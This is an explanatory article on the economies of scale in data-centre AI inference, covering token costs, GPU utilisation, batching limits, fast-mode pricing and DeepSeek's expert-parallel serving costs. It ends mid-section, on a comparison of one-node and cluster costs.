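# Economies of scale in data-centre AI inference

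## What a token costs and what counts as an economy of scale

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. It differs from training, the earlier process that sets the model's internal numbers. Most inference takes place in data centres, buildings that house thousands of computers with their own power supply and cooling, but anyone with a capable enough desktop computer can download a published model and run it at home. The same model answering the same question usually costs less to run in a data centre. Economists call a cost advantage that comes from size an economy of scale. Whether the data centre's advantage is an economy of scale, or comes from something else that large operators happen to have, depends on what goes into the cost of an answer.

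Models process and generate text in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. The unit cost of inference is what the operator of the machines spends per million tokens. Prices can fall even when this cost does not, because a seller can accept a thinner margin or a loss.

### How a model answers a request

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set during training. The machine that runs the model must hold all of them in memory before it can produce a token. That machine is usually built around a GPU, a chip that performs many multiplications at once. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. NVIDIA says its H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes a second from it.

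The work has two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, so it fetches each weight from memory and applies it to every token of the prompt. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. It has to fetch all the weights again for every token, because the fast storage on the chip itself is far too small to hold them. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) calculates that, for a 70-gigabyte model on one H100, reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds per token. This limits a single user to at most 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip can multiply.

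Prefill and decode load the chip very differently. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measures processor activity with a hardware counter for four models running on a version of the H100. During the main matrix multiplications, the counter averaged 92% in prefill and 9.4% in decode, with at most eight requests running at once.

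At every decode step, the machine must also read the KV cache (for "key-value"), a stored record of the conversation's earlier tokens. The model uses this record to choose the next token, and storing it saves the machine from recomputing it each time. Each request has its own cache. For Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, Ali and colleagues put the cache at about 160 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 128,000 tokens fills about 20 gigabytes. An H100 that already holds 70 gigabytes of weights has 10 gigabytes left, enough for roughly 60,000 tokens shared among everyone it is serving.

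A machine normally processes several requests together in one step, and the number of requests is called the batch size. Batching saves money because the machine reads the weights once for the whole batch. In the lecture *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), Reiner Pope, head of the chip startup MatX, compares batching to a railway timetable. A train leaves about every 20 milliseconds, full or not, carrying the requests that are ready, and any that don't fit wait for the next one. A request that has just missed its train therefore waits at most 20 milliseconds to board and another 20 for the step to finish, a delay no human reader would notice.

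Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. One model that Siavashi and colleagues tested divides much of its network into 128 "experts" and picks eight per token. Different tokens use different experts, so the operator still has to keep all of them in memory. Under expert parallelism, the operator spreads the experts over many chips, and each chip's experts process tokens from many users. Pope's example is a model with 256 experts on 64 chips, four to a chip.

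### The unit-cost identity

The cost of a token follows from two quantities, the cost of running the machine for an hour and the number of tokens it turns out in that hour:

Unit cost = hourly cost ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

Hourly cost = (hardware price ÷ hours of life) + (building, network, staff and maintenance per hour) + (power draw × power overhead × electricity price)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a measure of power overhead, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.25 means that cooling and power-supply losses add a quarter to the computers' consumption.

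Suppose a GPU and its share of the surrounding server cost $35,000 and last four years, or about 35,000 hours, which works out to $1.00 an hour. The building, network, staff and maintenance add 90 cents. If the machine draws one kilowatt, facility overhead raises that to 1.25 kilowatts, and electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds 10 cents, for a total of $2.00 an hour. At 1,000 tokens a second, the machine produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, at a cost of 56 cents per million. At 50 tokens a second, it produces 180,000 an hour, and the cost rises to $11.11 per million. These figures are invented to make the division easy and are not estimates of how much each item matters, although Pope and Erdil (2025, *Inference Economics of Language Models*) both use a rental rate of $2 an hour.

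Hardware and electricity are both part of a machine's hourly cost. Utilisation mainly affects how many tokens the machine produces per hour. A busier machine costs only slightly more per hour, because it draws somewhat more power, and spreads that cost over more tokens.

Real calculations have the same form. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips at $1.013 million, including power, cooling and maintenance. It then divides the cost per minute, 38 cents, by the measured number of tokens produced per minute. The study warns that the result holds only if there is enough work to keep the server producing at that rate.

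The results of such sums can change a good deal with how they charge for capital and how long they assume the equipment lasts. Dividing the purchase price by hours of life leaves out the return that the money could have earned elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group, includes that return in a model of a one-gigawatt American data centre, where each dollar spent on servers and networking costs 24 cents a year. At that rate the $35,000 machine would cost 96 cents an hour, which happens to be close to the figure from the invented four-year life. The assumed lifespan matters more. Epoch AI's data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year in the base case, about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

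Unit cost also depends on whose cost is counted. Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Benchmarks* that owning an A800, an older NVIDIA chip, costs about 78 cents an hour, while large cloud companies rent out comparable computing power for $2.82 to $5.64 an hour. Only part of the gap is profit, because the lower figure leaves out the rest of the server, the network and the staff. But the unit cost of a firm that rents its machines includes the cloud company's profit margin, so comparing it with the unit cost of a firm that owns its machines mixes price with cost.

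The cost per token also depends on which tokens an operator counts. Dividing the total cost by output tokens alone assigns the whole cost of processing prompts to the output, so it gives a higher figure than dividing by input and output tokens together, even for the same machine on the same day.

### Three meanings of "utilisation"

People use "GPU utilisation" for three different measures, which can differ by a factor of several hundred on one machine. Busy share is the fraction of hours in which a machine has work to do. Load utilisation is its actual output divided by the most it could produce in the same time. Arithmetic utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak calculating speed that the work uses.

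The number on an operator's monitoring screen is usually closest to busy share. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines this number as the percentage of a sampling period, a second or less, during which at least one program was executing on the chip. A single user's conversation is enough to push it towards 100%. For that reason, *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) uses load utilisation instead to calculate cost.

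The machine in the worked example runs the 70-billion-weight model for one user after another, all day, at about 50 tokens a second. Each token requires roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 140 billion operations. Fifty tokens a second therefore require 7 trillion operations a second. NVIDIA's datasheet implies a peak of 1,979 trillion for an H100 at this precision (the headline figure is double, but applies only to models with many zeros among their weights). The chip therefore uses about 0.35% of its peak arithmetic capacity, because its calculating units are idle most of the time while the next weights arrive from memory.

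| One machine at $2 an hour, able to produce 1,000 tokens a second | Busy share | Load utilisation | Arithmetic utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user at a time, all day | 100% | 5% | 0.35% | $11.11 |
| Full batches for 12 hours, then idle | 50% | 50% | 3.5% | $1.11 |
| Full batches all day | 100% | 100% | 7% | $0.56 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an arithmetic utilisation of 0.6% from the same calculation for the A100, the H100's predecessor. Measured values can be even lower. In *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026), an audio model handling requests one at a time on an H100 reached 0.096%. Software that batched the requests raised this to 9.95%, though some of the gain came from other efficiencies in the software. Low utilisation, even after batching, is poor evidence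 that an operator is wasting money, because a machine can be producing all that its memory allows.

More refined counters can still overstate useful work, because they count padding. Siavashi and colleagues found one that read about 72% while a model decoded 32 requests at once. The H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and decoding uses one row per request, so half of each block was padding. A single request fills 1.6% of a block.

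Only load utilisation belongs in the cost identity. Over a whole day, it equals busy share multiplied by the average load during the busy hours. A machine that works half the day at 40% of its maximum has a load utilisation of 20%, so its tokens cost about five times what they would at full load. An analyst can instead account for partial use by raising the machine's hourly cost, as Zhuang and colleagues do, but making both corrections would count the unused capacity twice. Epoch AI's model also contains a "utilization rate" of 71%, but this is the share of the site's electrical capacity in use and affects only the power bill.

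### Plant, firm and industry

Smith (1955), in *Survey of the Empirical Evidence on Economies of Scale*, equates economies of scale with a falling long-run average cost. The long run is a period long enough for producers to choose the size of their plant, so the comparison is between a small plant built for a small output and a large plant built for a large one. The economist Joe S. Bain, in the encyclopedia article *Economies of Scale*, makes the same comparison by measuring scale as the rate of output that a plant is best designed to produce and assuming that every plant runs at that rate.

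The minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which unit cost stops falling appreciably. Bain calls it the minimum optimal scale and attributes it to equipment that comes only in certain sizes, or works better in large ones, and that a small plant cannot buy a fraction of. Once a plant is big enough to use all such equipment fully, further growth can only duplicate the plant.

The weights impose a fixed cost on inference, because an operator needs a complete copy in memory whether it has one customer or a thousand. Once that copy is handling all the requests it can, serving more customers requires another copy on another set of chips, and reading the weights does not make the second set cheaper per token than the first.

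Bain defines a plant as a set of connected facilities on one site, and a firm as the organisation that controls one or more plants. A data centre is a plant by this definition, but it may contain hundreds of separate groups of chips, each with its own copy of a model. A scale effect within one group is little evidence of the value of having hundreds. The groups share the site's cooling and power supply. The firm handles software and purchasing, and can move work between sites.

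Costs can also fall because an entire industry grows, which economists call an external economy. The textbook chapter *Economies of Scale and Scope* gives the example of disk drives, which became cheaper as the production of personal computers rose, whichever company made the computers. Similarly, when worldwide demand makes memory or chips cheaper, a person running inference on one machine at home can benefit as well as the owner of a data centre. External economies may therefore make all inference cheaper without widening the cost gap between large and small operators.

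### Savings that resemble economies of scale

When a half-empty factory fills up, its unit cost falls even though its size has not changed. Smith complained that statistical studies of scale mostly ignored this. They treated each plant's recorded output as the output it was best suited to, an assumption Smith called "heroic". A company that buys ten GPUs but has work for only two is like the half-empty factory. It overestimated demand, and its tokens would have cost less if it had bought fewer GPUs.

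The case is harder when a company has bought the smallest machine that can hold its model and its customers use only 5% of it. On any given day this is also unused capacity, but the company cannot buy a twentieth of the machine, so its disadvantage persists however well it plans and disappears only as its output grows. By Bain's reasoning about lumps, this is a true economy of scale until the machine is full. A fair test is whether the small operator could remove the disadvantage by choosing different equipment for the same output. Renting by the token from a provider that pools many customers would also remove the buyer's disadvantage, but only by moving the work to a larger producer.

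Bain separates "real" economies, which reduce the physical resources needed per unit of output, from "strictly pecuniary" ones, in which a large buyer pays less for the same inputs. A volume discount on chips is pecuniary because it transfers money from the seller to the buyer without reducing the number of chips needed per token. Savings from a cheap site may not depend on size, since a small data centre beside a hydroelectric dam may pay less for power than a large one in a city. The electricity term in the identity includes both real and pecuniary savings. Better cooling saves electricity by lowering the power overhead, while a better contract lowers only the price per kilowatt-hour.

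Technical progress lowers costs over time at every scale. Smith noted that surveys of factories mixed old plants with new ones, so differences in age could be mistaken for differences in size. This mistake is easier to make with chips, because they improve quickly. The H100 reads its memory about 1.7 times as fast as the A100, so a user with one of each would see roughly that difference in decoding speed with no change in scale. A large operator with this year's chips and a hobbyist with a card from several years ago differ in both scale and chip generation, so a sound comparison has to hold the generation fixed or correct for it.

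A test for economies of scale also has to hold the product fixed. Smith defined scale for a single uniform product and warned against confusing the quantity of output with its other qualities. If an airline spends more to fly faster, for example, the extra cost is not an effect of its size. Tokens also vary in speed and in the quality of the model that produces them. Pope's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, mentioned services that deliver tokens 2.5 times as fast for six times the price, and Pope attributed most of that premium to smaller batches. An operator offering the fast service could have a higher unit cost than a much smaller rival offering the slow one, even if both ran their machines as efficiently as possible.

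## One GPU from nearly idle to fully loaded

Batching lets a GPU read the weights once for all the requests in a batch. This saving has a limit, which a short calculation can find for a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token).

### Batch size and cost

Each decode step consists of two jobs, reading memory and calculating. They overlap, because the chip can calculate with some weights while it fetches the next, so the slower job sets the length of the step:

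Step time = the larger of memory time and calculating time

Memory time = (size of weights + batch size × KV cache per request) ÷ memory bandwidth

Calculating time = batch size × operations per token ÷ calculating speed

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip reads its memory. Each step produces one token for every request in the batch, so the cost per token is the cost of running the machine for one step divided by the batch size. As the batch grows, each token's share of the weight reading shrinks. The amount of KV cache reading and calculation per token stays the same, because each request has its own KV cache and needs its own calculations.

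Pope, who derived these relationships on a blackboard for Patel, then solved for the batch size at which calculating takes as long as reading the weights. Without the KV cache, the answer for a dense model is:

Balance point = calculating speed × bytes per weight ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

The 2 stands for the two operations per weight. For an H100 and one-byte weights, the balance point is 1,979 trillion ÷ (2 × 3.35 trillion), or about 295 requests. The model's size doesn't affect this number, because doubling the number of weights doubles both the reading time and the calculation time. Pope puts the figure at around 300 for most GPUs and considers it fairly stable across chip generations. In practice, operators aim for two or three times as many requests, because real machines fall short of their rated speeds. Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches, because the chip reads many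 weights that any one token does not use.

The table applies the formulas to the 70-gigabyte model on an H100 at $2 an hour, with 1,000 tokens of conversation per request. It assumes the chip reaches its rated speeds.

| Requests in the batch | Memory time | Calculating time | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 0.07 ms | 48 | $11.63 |
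| 10 | 21.4 ms | 0.7 ms | 47 | $1.19 |
| 60 | 23.8 ms | 4.2 ms | 42 | $0.22 |
| 295 | 35.0 ms | 20.9 ms | 29 | $0.07 |
| 910 | 64.4 ms | 64.4 ms | 16 | $0.04 |

Ten users can share the machine at about a tenth of the cost per token, and each user's output slows by only one token a second. Reading the KV cache also uses bandwidth, which raises the balance point from 295 requests to about 910.

Neither of the two largest batches fits on one H100, which has room for about 60 such conversations alongside the model's weights. Four H100s would have 250 gigabytes left after loading the same model, and 910 conversations need 146 gigabytes. If the four chips divided the work perfectly, they would run four times as fast at four times the hourly cost. The same output would therefore still cost 4 cents, and each user would get 62 tokens a second instead of 16.

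A buyer without enough work for four GPUs cannot reach that cost, so this is a true economy of scale, but four GPUs are enough to capture all of it. Once requests exceed the balance point, Erdil recommends starting another copy of the model, because a larger batch would slow every request without making tokens cheaper.

### Forty-two runs on H100 chips

Patil measured the cost curve on real machines by varying the number of requests that arrived each second. The experiment used one dense model, Llama 3.1 8B, and two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B. Patil ran each with 16-bit and with 8-bit weights, at seven arrival rates from 1 to 200 requests a second, for a total of 42 runs. Every request had a prompt of 512 random tokens and an answer of 256. The machine was a Microsoft cloud server with two H100s, at a list price of $6.98 an hour for each. The dense model with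 16-bit weights gave these results:

| Requests per second | Median wait for the first token | Cost per million output tokens | Multiple of the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | $7.60 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 44 ms | $1.54 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 49 ms | $0.79 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 114 ms | $0.37 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 418 ms | $0.32 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 2,561 ms | $0.31 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 3,748 ms | $0.31 | 1.00 |

Nearly all the saving came as the load rose to 25 requests a second, roughly the traffic of 1,500 people each sending one request a minute. The GPU could produce at most 6,238 tokens a second, or about 24 answers, so beyond that rate extra requests joined a queue.

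Mixtral, which used both GPUs, cost $15.25 per million output tokens at 1 request a second, $3.16 at 5 and $0.87 at 25. By 25 requests a second, a queue had formed because the GPUs could finish only about 17 answers a second.

Across the six combinations of model and precision, the cost at 1 request a second was between 17.5 and 36.3 times the lowest cost, with the widest spread for Qwen with 8-bit weights. These multiples depend heavily on the lowest request rate tested. At 1 request a second, every model produced about 255 tokens a second, because users asked for no more. The 36.3 is Qwen's maximum of 9,271 tokens a second divided by that 255, so starting at one request every ten seconds would have made the spread about ten times as wide. In a one-hour live trial that included a nearly idle spell, Mixtral's cost per million tokens ranged from $8.23 in the cheapest minute to $5,379 in the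 most expensive. Patil treats the ratio between those two costs as an artefact of measuring minute by minute.

For the dense model, though, nearly all of the 24-fold saving came from batching, and hardly any from filling idle time. The model's 16-bit weights take up 16 gigabytes, and this version of the H100 reads 3.9 terabytes a second from memory, so without batching it could produce at most about 240 tokens a second. Even the lowest arrival rate required close to that many, so without batching the GPU would have had little idle time to fill.

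When Patil repeated the experiment on A100s, the spread narrowed to between 7.0 and 11.4 times, because the older chip reaches its maximum output sooner. The A100's lower rental price, which Patil also credits, cannot affect the ratio, because it reduces the cost at low load and at full load in the same proportion. At full load the chip generation made little difference. The dense model with 16-bit weights cost $0.35 on an A100 and $0.31 on an H100, and Mixtral cost $0.87 on either. Moving Mixtral from two A100s to four increased its maximum output by only a third, so the cost rose to $1.30. The four-H100 example's assumption that work divides perfectly is therefore optimistic, at least for chips with a slow connection between them.

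The dollar figures depend on three choices. The list price is about three and a half times the $2 an hour that Pope and Erdil use, so an operator with cheaper GPUs would have much lower costs but the same ratios. For the two models that fit on one GPU, Patil assumed another customer was paying for the server's second GPU. An operator who had to rent the whole server would pay twice as much per token. Counting only output tokens also triples the cost per token, because the prompt was twice as long as the answer.

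Real traffic would differ from the synthetic prompts. Many real prompts begin with the same instructions, and when Patil let the server reuse its work on them, the cost at high load fell by 20 to 22%. Requests of varying length widened the cost spread, to 47.6 times for Qwen with 8-bit weights. The tests at the highest rates also covered only a short burst of traffic. At 200 requests a second, all 500 measured requests arrived within about 2.5 seconds. Longer runs with the 8-bit Llama came within about 10% of the original minimum cost, which suggests that the burst did not distort the result much. The small size of the models is a larger limitation. The largest, Mixtral, has 46.7 billion weights, while Pope's example of a mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek V3, has about 700 billion.

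### What stops the gain

Patil measured the lowest costs without limiting how long users waited. At those loads, the slowest 1% of requests took at least two seconds to return a first token. Patil then looked for the cheapest results that would suit an interactive service, with 99% of requests getting their first token within 300 milliseconds and later tokens within 50 milliseconds each. The cost rose by between 13% and 91%, depending on the model. Mixtral with 16-bit weights had the largest increase, because it could meet the limits only at 10 requests a second or fewer.

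Memory sets a limit at about the same point. Pope explained to Patel that a decode step tends to last about 20 milliseconds because a chip takes roughly that long to read its entire memory once. A longer step would leave time to read the same weights and caches again, which would be useless. The H100 takes 24 milliseconds for a full read, which allows about 41 steps a second. Erdil concludes that extra memory would not make an H100 service cheaper if the service already delivered more than 41 tokens a second to each user. An operator whose customers accept slower output could use the extra memory for a larger batch.

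Long conversations use up both memory and bandwidth. In the 70-gigabyte example, once a conversation passes about 1,500 tokens, reading its cache takes longer than calculating its next token. Beyond that length, no batch can keep the calculating units fully busy. One H100 has room for only six conversations of 10,000 tokens. Serving them would cost about $2.20 per million tokens, ten times as much as serving 60 conversations of 1,000 tokens.

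In longer conversations, the GPU can read more cache than weights. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Generating each token requires reading 36 gigabytes of cache per request, so a batch of seven already reads more cache than weights. At $2 per GPU-hour, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, and no batch size can lower this. Erdil expects long conversations with DeepSeek-V3 to cost about a sixth as much because its cache is about a sixth of the size.

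Patil found a smaller effect with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024. At 25 requests a second, each output token cost 2.4 to 2.7 times as much as it did with the short requests, and at 100 requests a second it cost 3.2 to 3.7 times as much.

Prices are less consistent, so they are weak evidence of where this cost begins to rise. Pope told Patel that Google's 50% surcharge on Gemini 3.1 prompts above 200,000 tokens probably marks roughly the point where reading the cache overtakes calculating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double the input price and 1.5 times the output price for prompts above 272,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives one rate per token for almost all current models, whether the request has 9,000 tokens or 900,000, but lists five times the usual price for Claude Haiku 5.5 above 100,000 tokens.

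The gap between input and output prices may be a better clue. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 charge five times as much for an output token as for an input token. Prefill is limited by how fast the GPU can calculate, so if decode ran at its balance point, an output token would take about as much machine time as an input token. In the discussion with Patel, Pope therefore took a fivefold gap as a sign that memory still limits decode by a wide margin, even for companies with enormous traffic. This assumes that prices follow costs, which Pope expects competition to ensure.

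### Paying for speed

An operator can speed up answers by dividing a model among more chips, so that each has fewer weights to read. This wouldn't raise the cost per token if the chips didn't have to combine their results several times in each of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer, each with a fixed delay of about 7 microseconds, which adds up to more than 2 milliseconds per token for a model with 80 layers. The delay grows as more chips take part, until adding another chip loses more time than it saves. Larger batches also give the chips more data to exchange, so to go faster the operator has to shrink the batch as well, which leaves fewer users to share the cost of reading the weights.

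Erdil calculates the lowest cost per token at each speed. One efficient setup for Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights uses seven H100s and a batch of 136, giving each user 107 tokens a second at 27 cents per million tokens. The model's top speed is 189 tokens a second, with 24 GPUs working on a single request. At $2 an hour for each GPU, those tokens would cost about $70 per million, which is roughly 260 times the cost of the seven-GPU setup for less than twice the speed.

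Both arrangements rely on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Erdil estimates that this technique alone raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and adds only 12% to the cost. The calculations are theoretical, but they agree with at least one fact about the market. In 2024 the leading provider of Llama 3 70B on NVIDIA chips was faster for its price than Erdil's model allowed without speculative decoding, but within the limit the model gave with it.

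AI companies now sell extra speed as "fast mode". The sixfold price that Patel mentioned to Pope matches Anthropic's launch price in February 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded it as $150 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, against the normal $25. By late November, Anthropic was charging twice the standard price for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, still for up to 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI also charges double for fast mode on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Speed* describes an earlier version for its coding agent that used 2 to 2.5 times as many credits for 1.5 times the speed.

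The four-H100 example gives a rough idea of what such a speed-up might cost. Cutting the batch from 910 requests to about 100 would make each user's answer 2.5 times as fast and each token 3.6 times as expensive, ignoring communication delays. That 3.6-fold increase lies between Anthropic's launch premium and its current one. The premium fell by two-thirds in nine months while the advertised speed-up stayed the same, so batch size alone cannot have determined it. Better speculative decoding, newer chips, competition or a change in the standard service could each account for some of the fall.

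Neither company discloses how its fast mode works. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes the same model in "a faster inference configuration" and promises faster output but not an earlier first token. Smaller decode batches would have that effect, but so would speculative decoding. Anthropic also keeps separate caches for fast and standard requests, as it would if the two kinds of request ran on different machines.

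Some of the premium probably pays for reliability. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises steadier speed even at peak demand, and until July 2026 the company called the service "Priority processing". Google's *Priority inference* costs 75 to 100% more than its standard service. Keeping chips in reserve for busy periods costs money even if the batch size never changes.

Anthropic and OpenAI both halve the price for work that does not need an immediate answer. When Patel asked whether a "slow mode" could be much cheaper still, Pope replied that it would not help much, because every request needs its own calculations and cache reads however long the customer waits. However, an operator can run requests that can wait when its machines would otherwise be idle, which may explain part of the discount.

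## DeepSeek's cluster and the smallest efficient installation

Four GPUs can run a dense 70-billion-weight model at close to its lowest cost. The strongest openly available models are now mostly mixture-of-experts models, which need many more simultaneous requests, and therefore more machines, to run efficiently. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models and in early 2025 published a day's operating figures for its service. Its V3 and R1 models share a design that has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

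### Why a mixture of experts needs a larger batch

In 58 of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, and a further "shared" expert processes every token. This design suits a single user because the machine reads only 37 billion weights per token instead of 671 billion. But a second user's token will mostly go to different experts, so the machine has to read those as well.

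Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, calculate how many experts a batch uses on average:

Experts in use per layer = 256 × (1 − (31/32)^batch size)

The fraction 31/32 is the chance that a token does not pick a particular expert.

| Requests in the batch | Experts in use per layer | Requests sharing each expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 70 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 163 | 1.6 |
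| 128 | 252 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 256 | 31 |
| 9,440 | 256 | 295 |

Ten users of DeepSeek-V3 share the attention weights, which relate each token to earlier ones, but they hardly share the experts, whereas ten users of a dense model share every weight the machine reads. Once there are more than about 130 requests, nearly all the experts are in use, so another request adds few weights to read.

An H100 reaches its balance point at about 295 tokens per expert. Since each token goes to one in every 32 experts, reaching that point requires about 9,440 requests. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) calls this factor of 32 the "MoE tax". Yuan and Long calculate 4,700 requests because they assume 4-bit weights, which take half as long to read.

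The formula assumes that all experts are equally likely to be used. When Mazurek and Schreiber measured a real system at a batch size of 32, it ran faster than they had predicted, probably because the requests concentrated on fewer experts.

A batch of 9,440 also needs a lot of memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of the model's KV cache as 70 kilobytes per token, so a 5,000-token conversation needs 0.35 gigabytes and 9,440 of them need 3.3 terabytes. A standard server, or node, with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes, which is too little even for the model's weights at one byte each.

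### How expert parallelism works

DeepSeek spreads one copy of the experts over many nodes. Each GPU serves its own group of users. It stores their KV caches and a full copy of the attention weights, so it can compute attention alone. At each layer, a small routing calculation then picks eight experts for every token, and the GPU sends the token's data to the GPUs that hold those experts, a step called dispatch. Each expert processes the tokens from all the GPUs as one batch and returns the results, which the original GPU adds together before starting the next layer.

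Spreading the experts also frees memory for caches. The table uses Mazurek and Schreiber's weight sizes. It assumes 80-gigabyte GPUs and, as in DeepSeek's arrangement, spare copies of 32 experts.

| GPUs sharing one set of experts | Weights on each GPU | Memory left on each GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 109 GB | does not fit |
| 16 | 63 GB | 17 GB |
| 32 | 40 GB | 40 GB |
| 72 | 27 GB | 53 GB |
| 144 | 22 GB | 58 GB |
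| 288 | 20 GB | 60 GB |

Software buffers take some of the remaining memory, and Mazurek and Schreiber had only about 20 gigabytes per GPU for caches in their 32-GPU system. Going from 16 GPUs to 72 triples the remaining memory on each one, while going from 72 to 288 adds only about 15%, because every GPU needs its own 11 gigabytes of attention weights.

The first drawback of this arrangement is the time spent on communication. In each layer, a GPU sends about 7,000 numbers per token to each of nine experts, at one byte per number, and receives as many back from each at two bytes per number. Over the whole model, that is about 12 megabytes per token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that communication alone takes 14.8 milliseconds per step if each GPU processes 32 tokens at a time and exchanges data at 50 gigabytes a second, the speed of a typical link between nodes. No user can then get more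 than 67 tokens a second. At 900 gigabytes a second, the speed inside NVIDIA's newer 72-GPU racks, the theoretical limit rises to about 1,200.

DeepSeek hides much of the delay by splitting each batch in two, so the GPUs can calculate for one half while the other half's data is in transit. This also works better at scale. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports tests on H100s by the team behind SGLang, a free program for running models. Splitting the batch raised decode output by 25.5% with 256 requests per GPU, but lowered it by 27% with 32.

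The second drawback is uneven load. Some experts are much more popular than others, and the whole group has to wait for its busiest GPU. DeepSeek keeps extra copies of the popular experts and moves them around as demand changes. In LMSYS's tests, this balancing multiplied output by 1.49 in prefill and 2.54 in decode, although the team had tuned the placement on the same kind of text it used in the test. In its simulations, the imbalance also grew with the number of GPUs, which is a disadvantage for very large groups. A year later, LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) described loads as still uneven and proposed two more remedies.

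### A day at DeepSeek

*DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025), which DeepSeek published on GitHub, gives operating figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. The figures include all traffic from the website, the app and paying developers. DeepSeek ran prefill in units of 32 GPUs and decode in units of 144, all of them H800s, the version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China.

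The service used 226.75 nodes on average and 278 at peak. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost $87,072 for the day. It read 608 billion input tokens, 56% of which it had already processed and stored, and wrote 168 billion output tokens. Dividing the total cost by the output gives 52 cents per million output tokens.

DeepSeek did not say how it divided the nodes between the two stages, but readers can calculate the split from its average speeds of 73,700 input tokens and 14,800 output tokens a second per node.

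| Stage | Nodes needed, on average | Cost for the day | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 95 | $36,700 | $0.06 (input) |
| Decode | 131 | $50,400 | $0.30 (output) |

The two node counts add up to almost exactly 226.75. The published speeds are therefore averages over all the time the nodes were assigned to inference, including slack periods, rather than peak speeds.

The same method gives an estimate of the batch size. A decode unit of 18 nodes generated about 266,000 tokens a second, and each user received 20 to 22 a second, so the unit was serving roughly 12,700 requests at once. That is about 350 tokens for each copy of an expert, a little above the balance point of 295. DeepSeek had enough traffic to fill about seven such units.

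If DeepSeek had charged its R1 prices for every token, it would have taken in $562,027, for a profit equal to 545% of its GPU costs, or 85% of revenue. DeepSeek said its real revenue was "substantially lower", without giving a figure, because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and developers got a discount at night. It needed only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the GPUs, but that excludes the cost of research, training and the staff who wrote the software.

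DeepSeek averaged 226.75 nodes because it used every node for inference at busy times of day and moved some to research and training at night. A company that only runs inference could not make this saving. Paying for 278 nodes around the clock would have cost $106,752, or 23% more, for the same tokens.

### The same model on 96 H100s

In May 2025 LMSYS came close to DeepSeek's results using published software on 12 rented nodes. Its decode group of 72 H100s produced 22,282 tokens a second per node, and LMSYS put the cost at 20 cents per million output tokens. That cost matches a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and covers only decode, so the comparable figure for DeepSeek is 30 cents, not 52.

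The reproduction had an easier workload than DeepSeek's service. Its conversations were 2,000 tokens long, compared with an average of 4,989 at DeepSeek, and the test supplied an unbroken stream of requests. Each user also got about 10 tokens a second, half of DeepSeek's speed, and waited two to five seconds for the first token. LMSYS said 20 cents was about a fifth of the cost of DeepSeek's own service, but it was comparing its own cost with the price DeepSeek charged.

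The team also ran the same hardware as separate groups of 16 GPUs, with a more conventional way of splitting the model, and output per node was 5.2 times lower. LMSYS attributes most of the larger group's advantage to batches four times as large, which fitted in memory because each GPU held fewer weights. Some of the advantage came from faster software that only the larger group used, so 5.2 is probably an upper estimate of the gain from using 72 GPUs instead of 16.

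### Is one node 80 times as expensive?

Yuan and Long calculate a much larger advantage. By their estimate, DeepSeek-R1 costs about $21 per million output tokens on one node of eight H100s, about 80 times the 26 cents it costs on a 96-GPU cluster. The node serves 16 users at 17 tokens a second each. If it serves 100 users at 6 tokens a second each, its cost falls to $9.41, or 36 times the cluster's, but they dismiss this speed as too slow for anyone to want.

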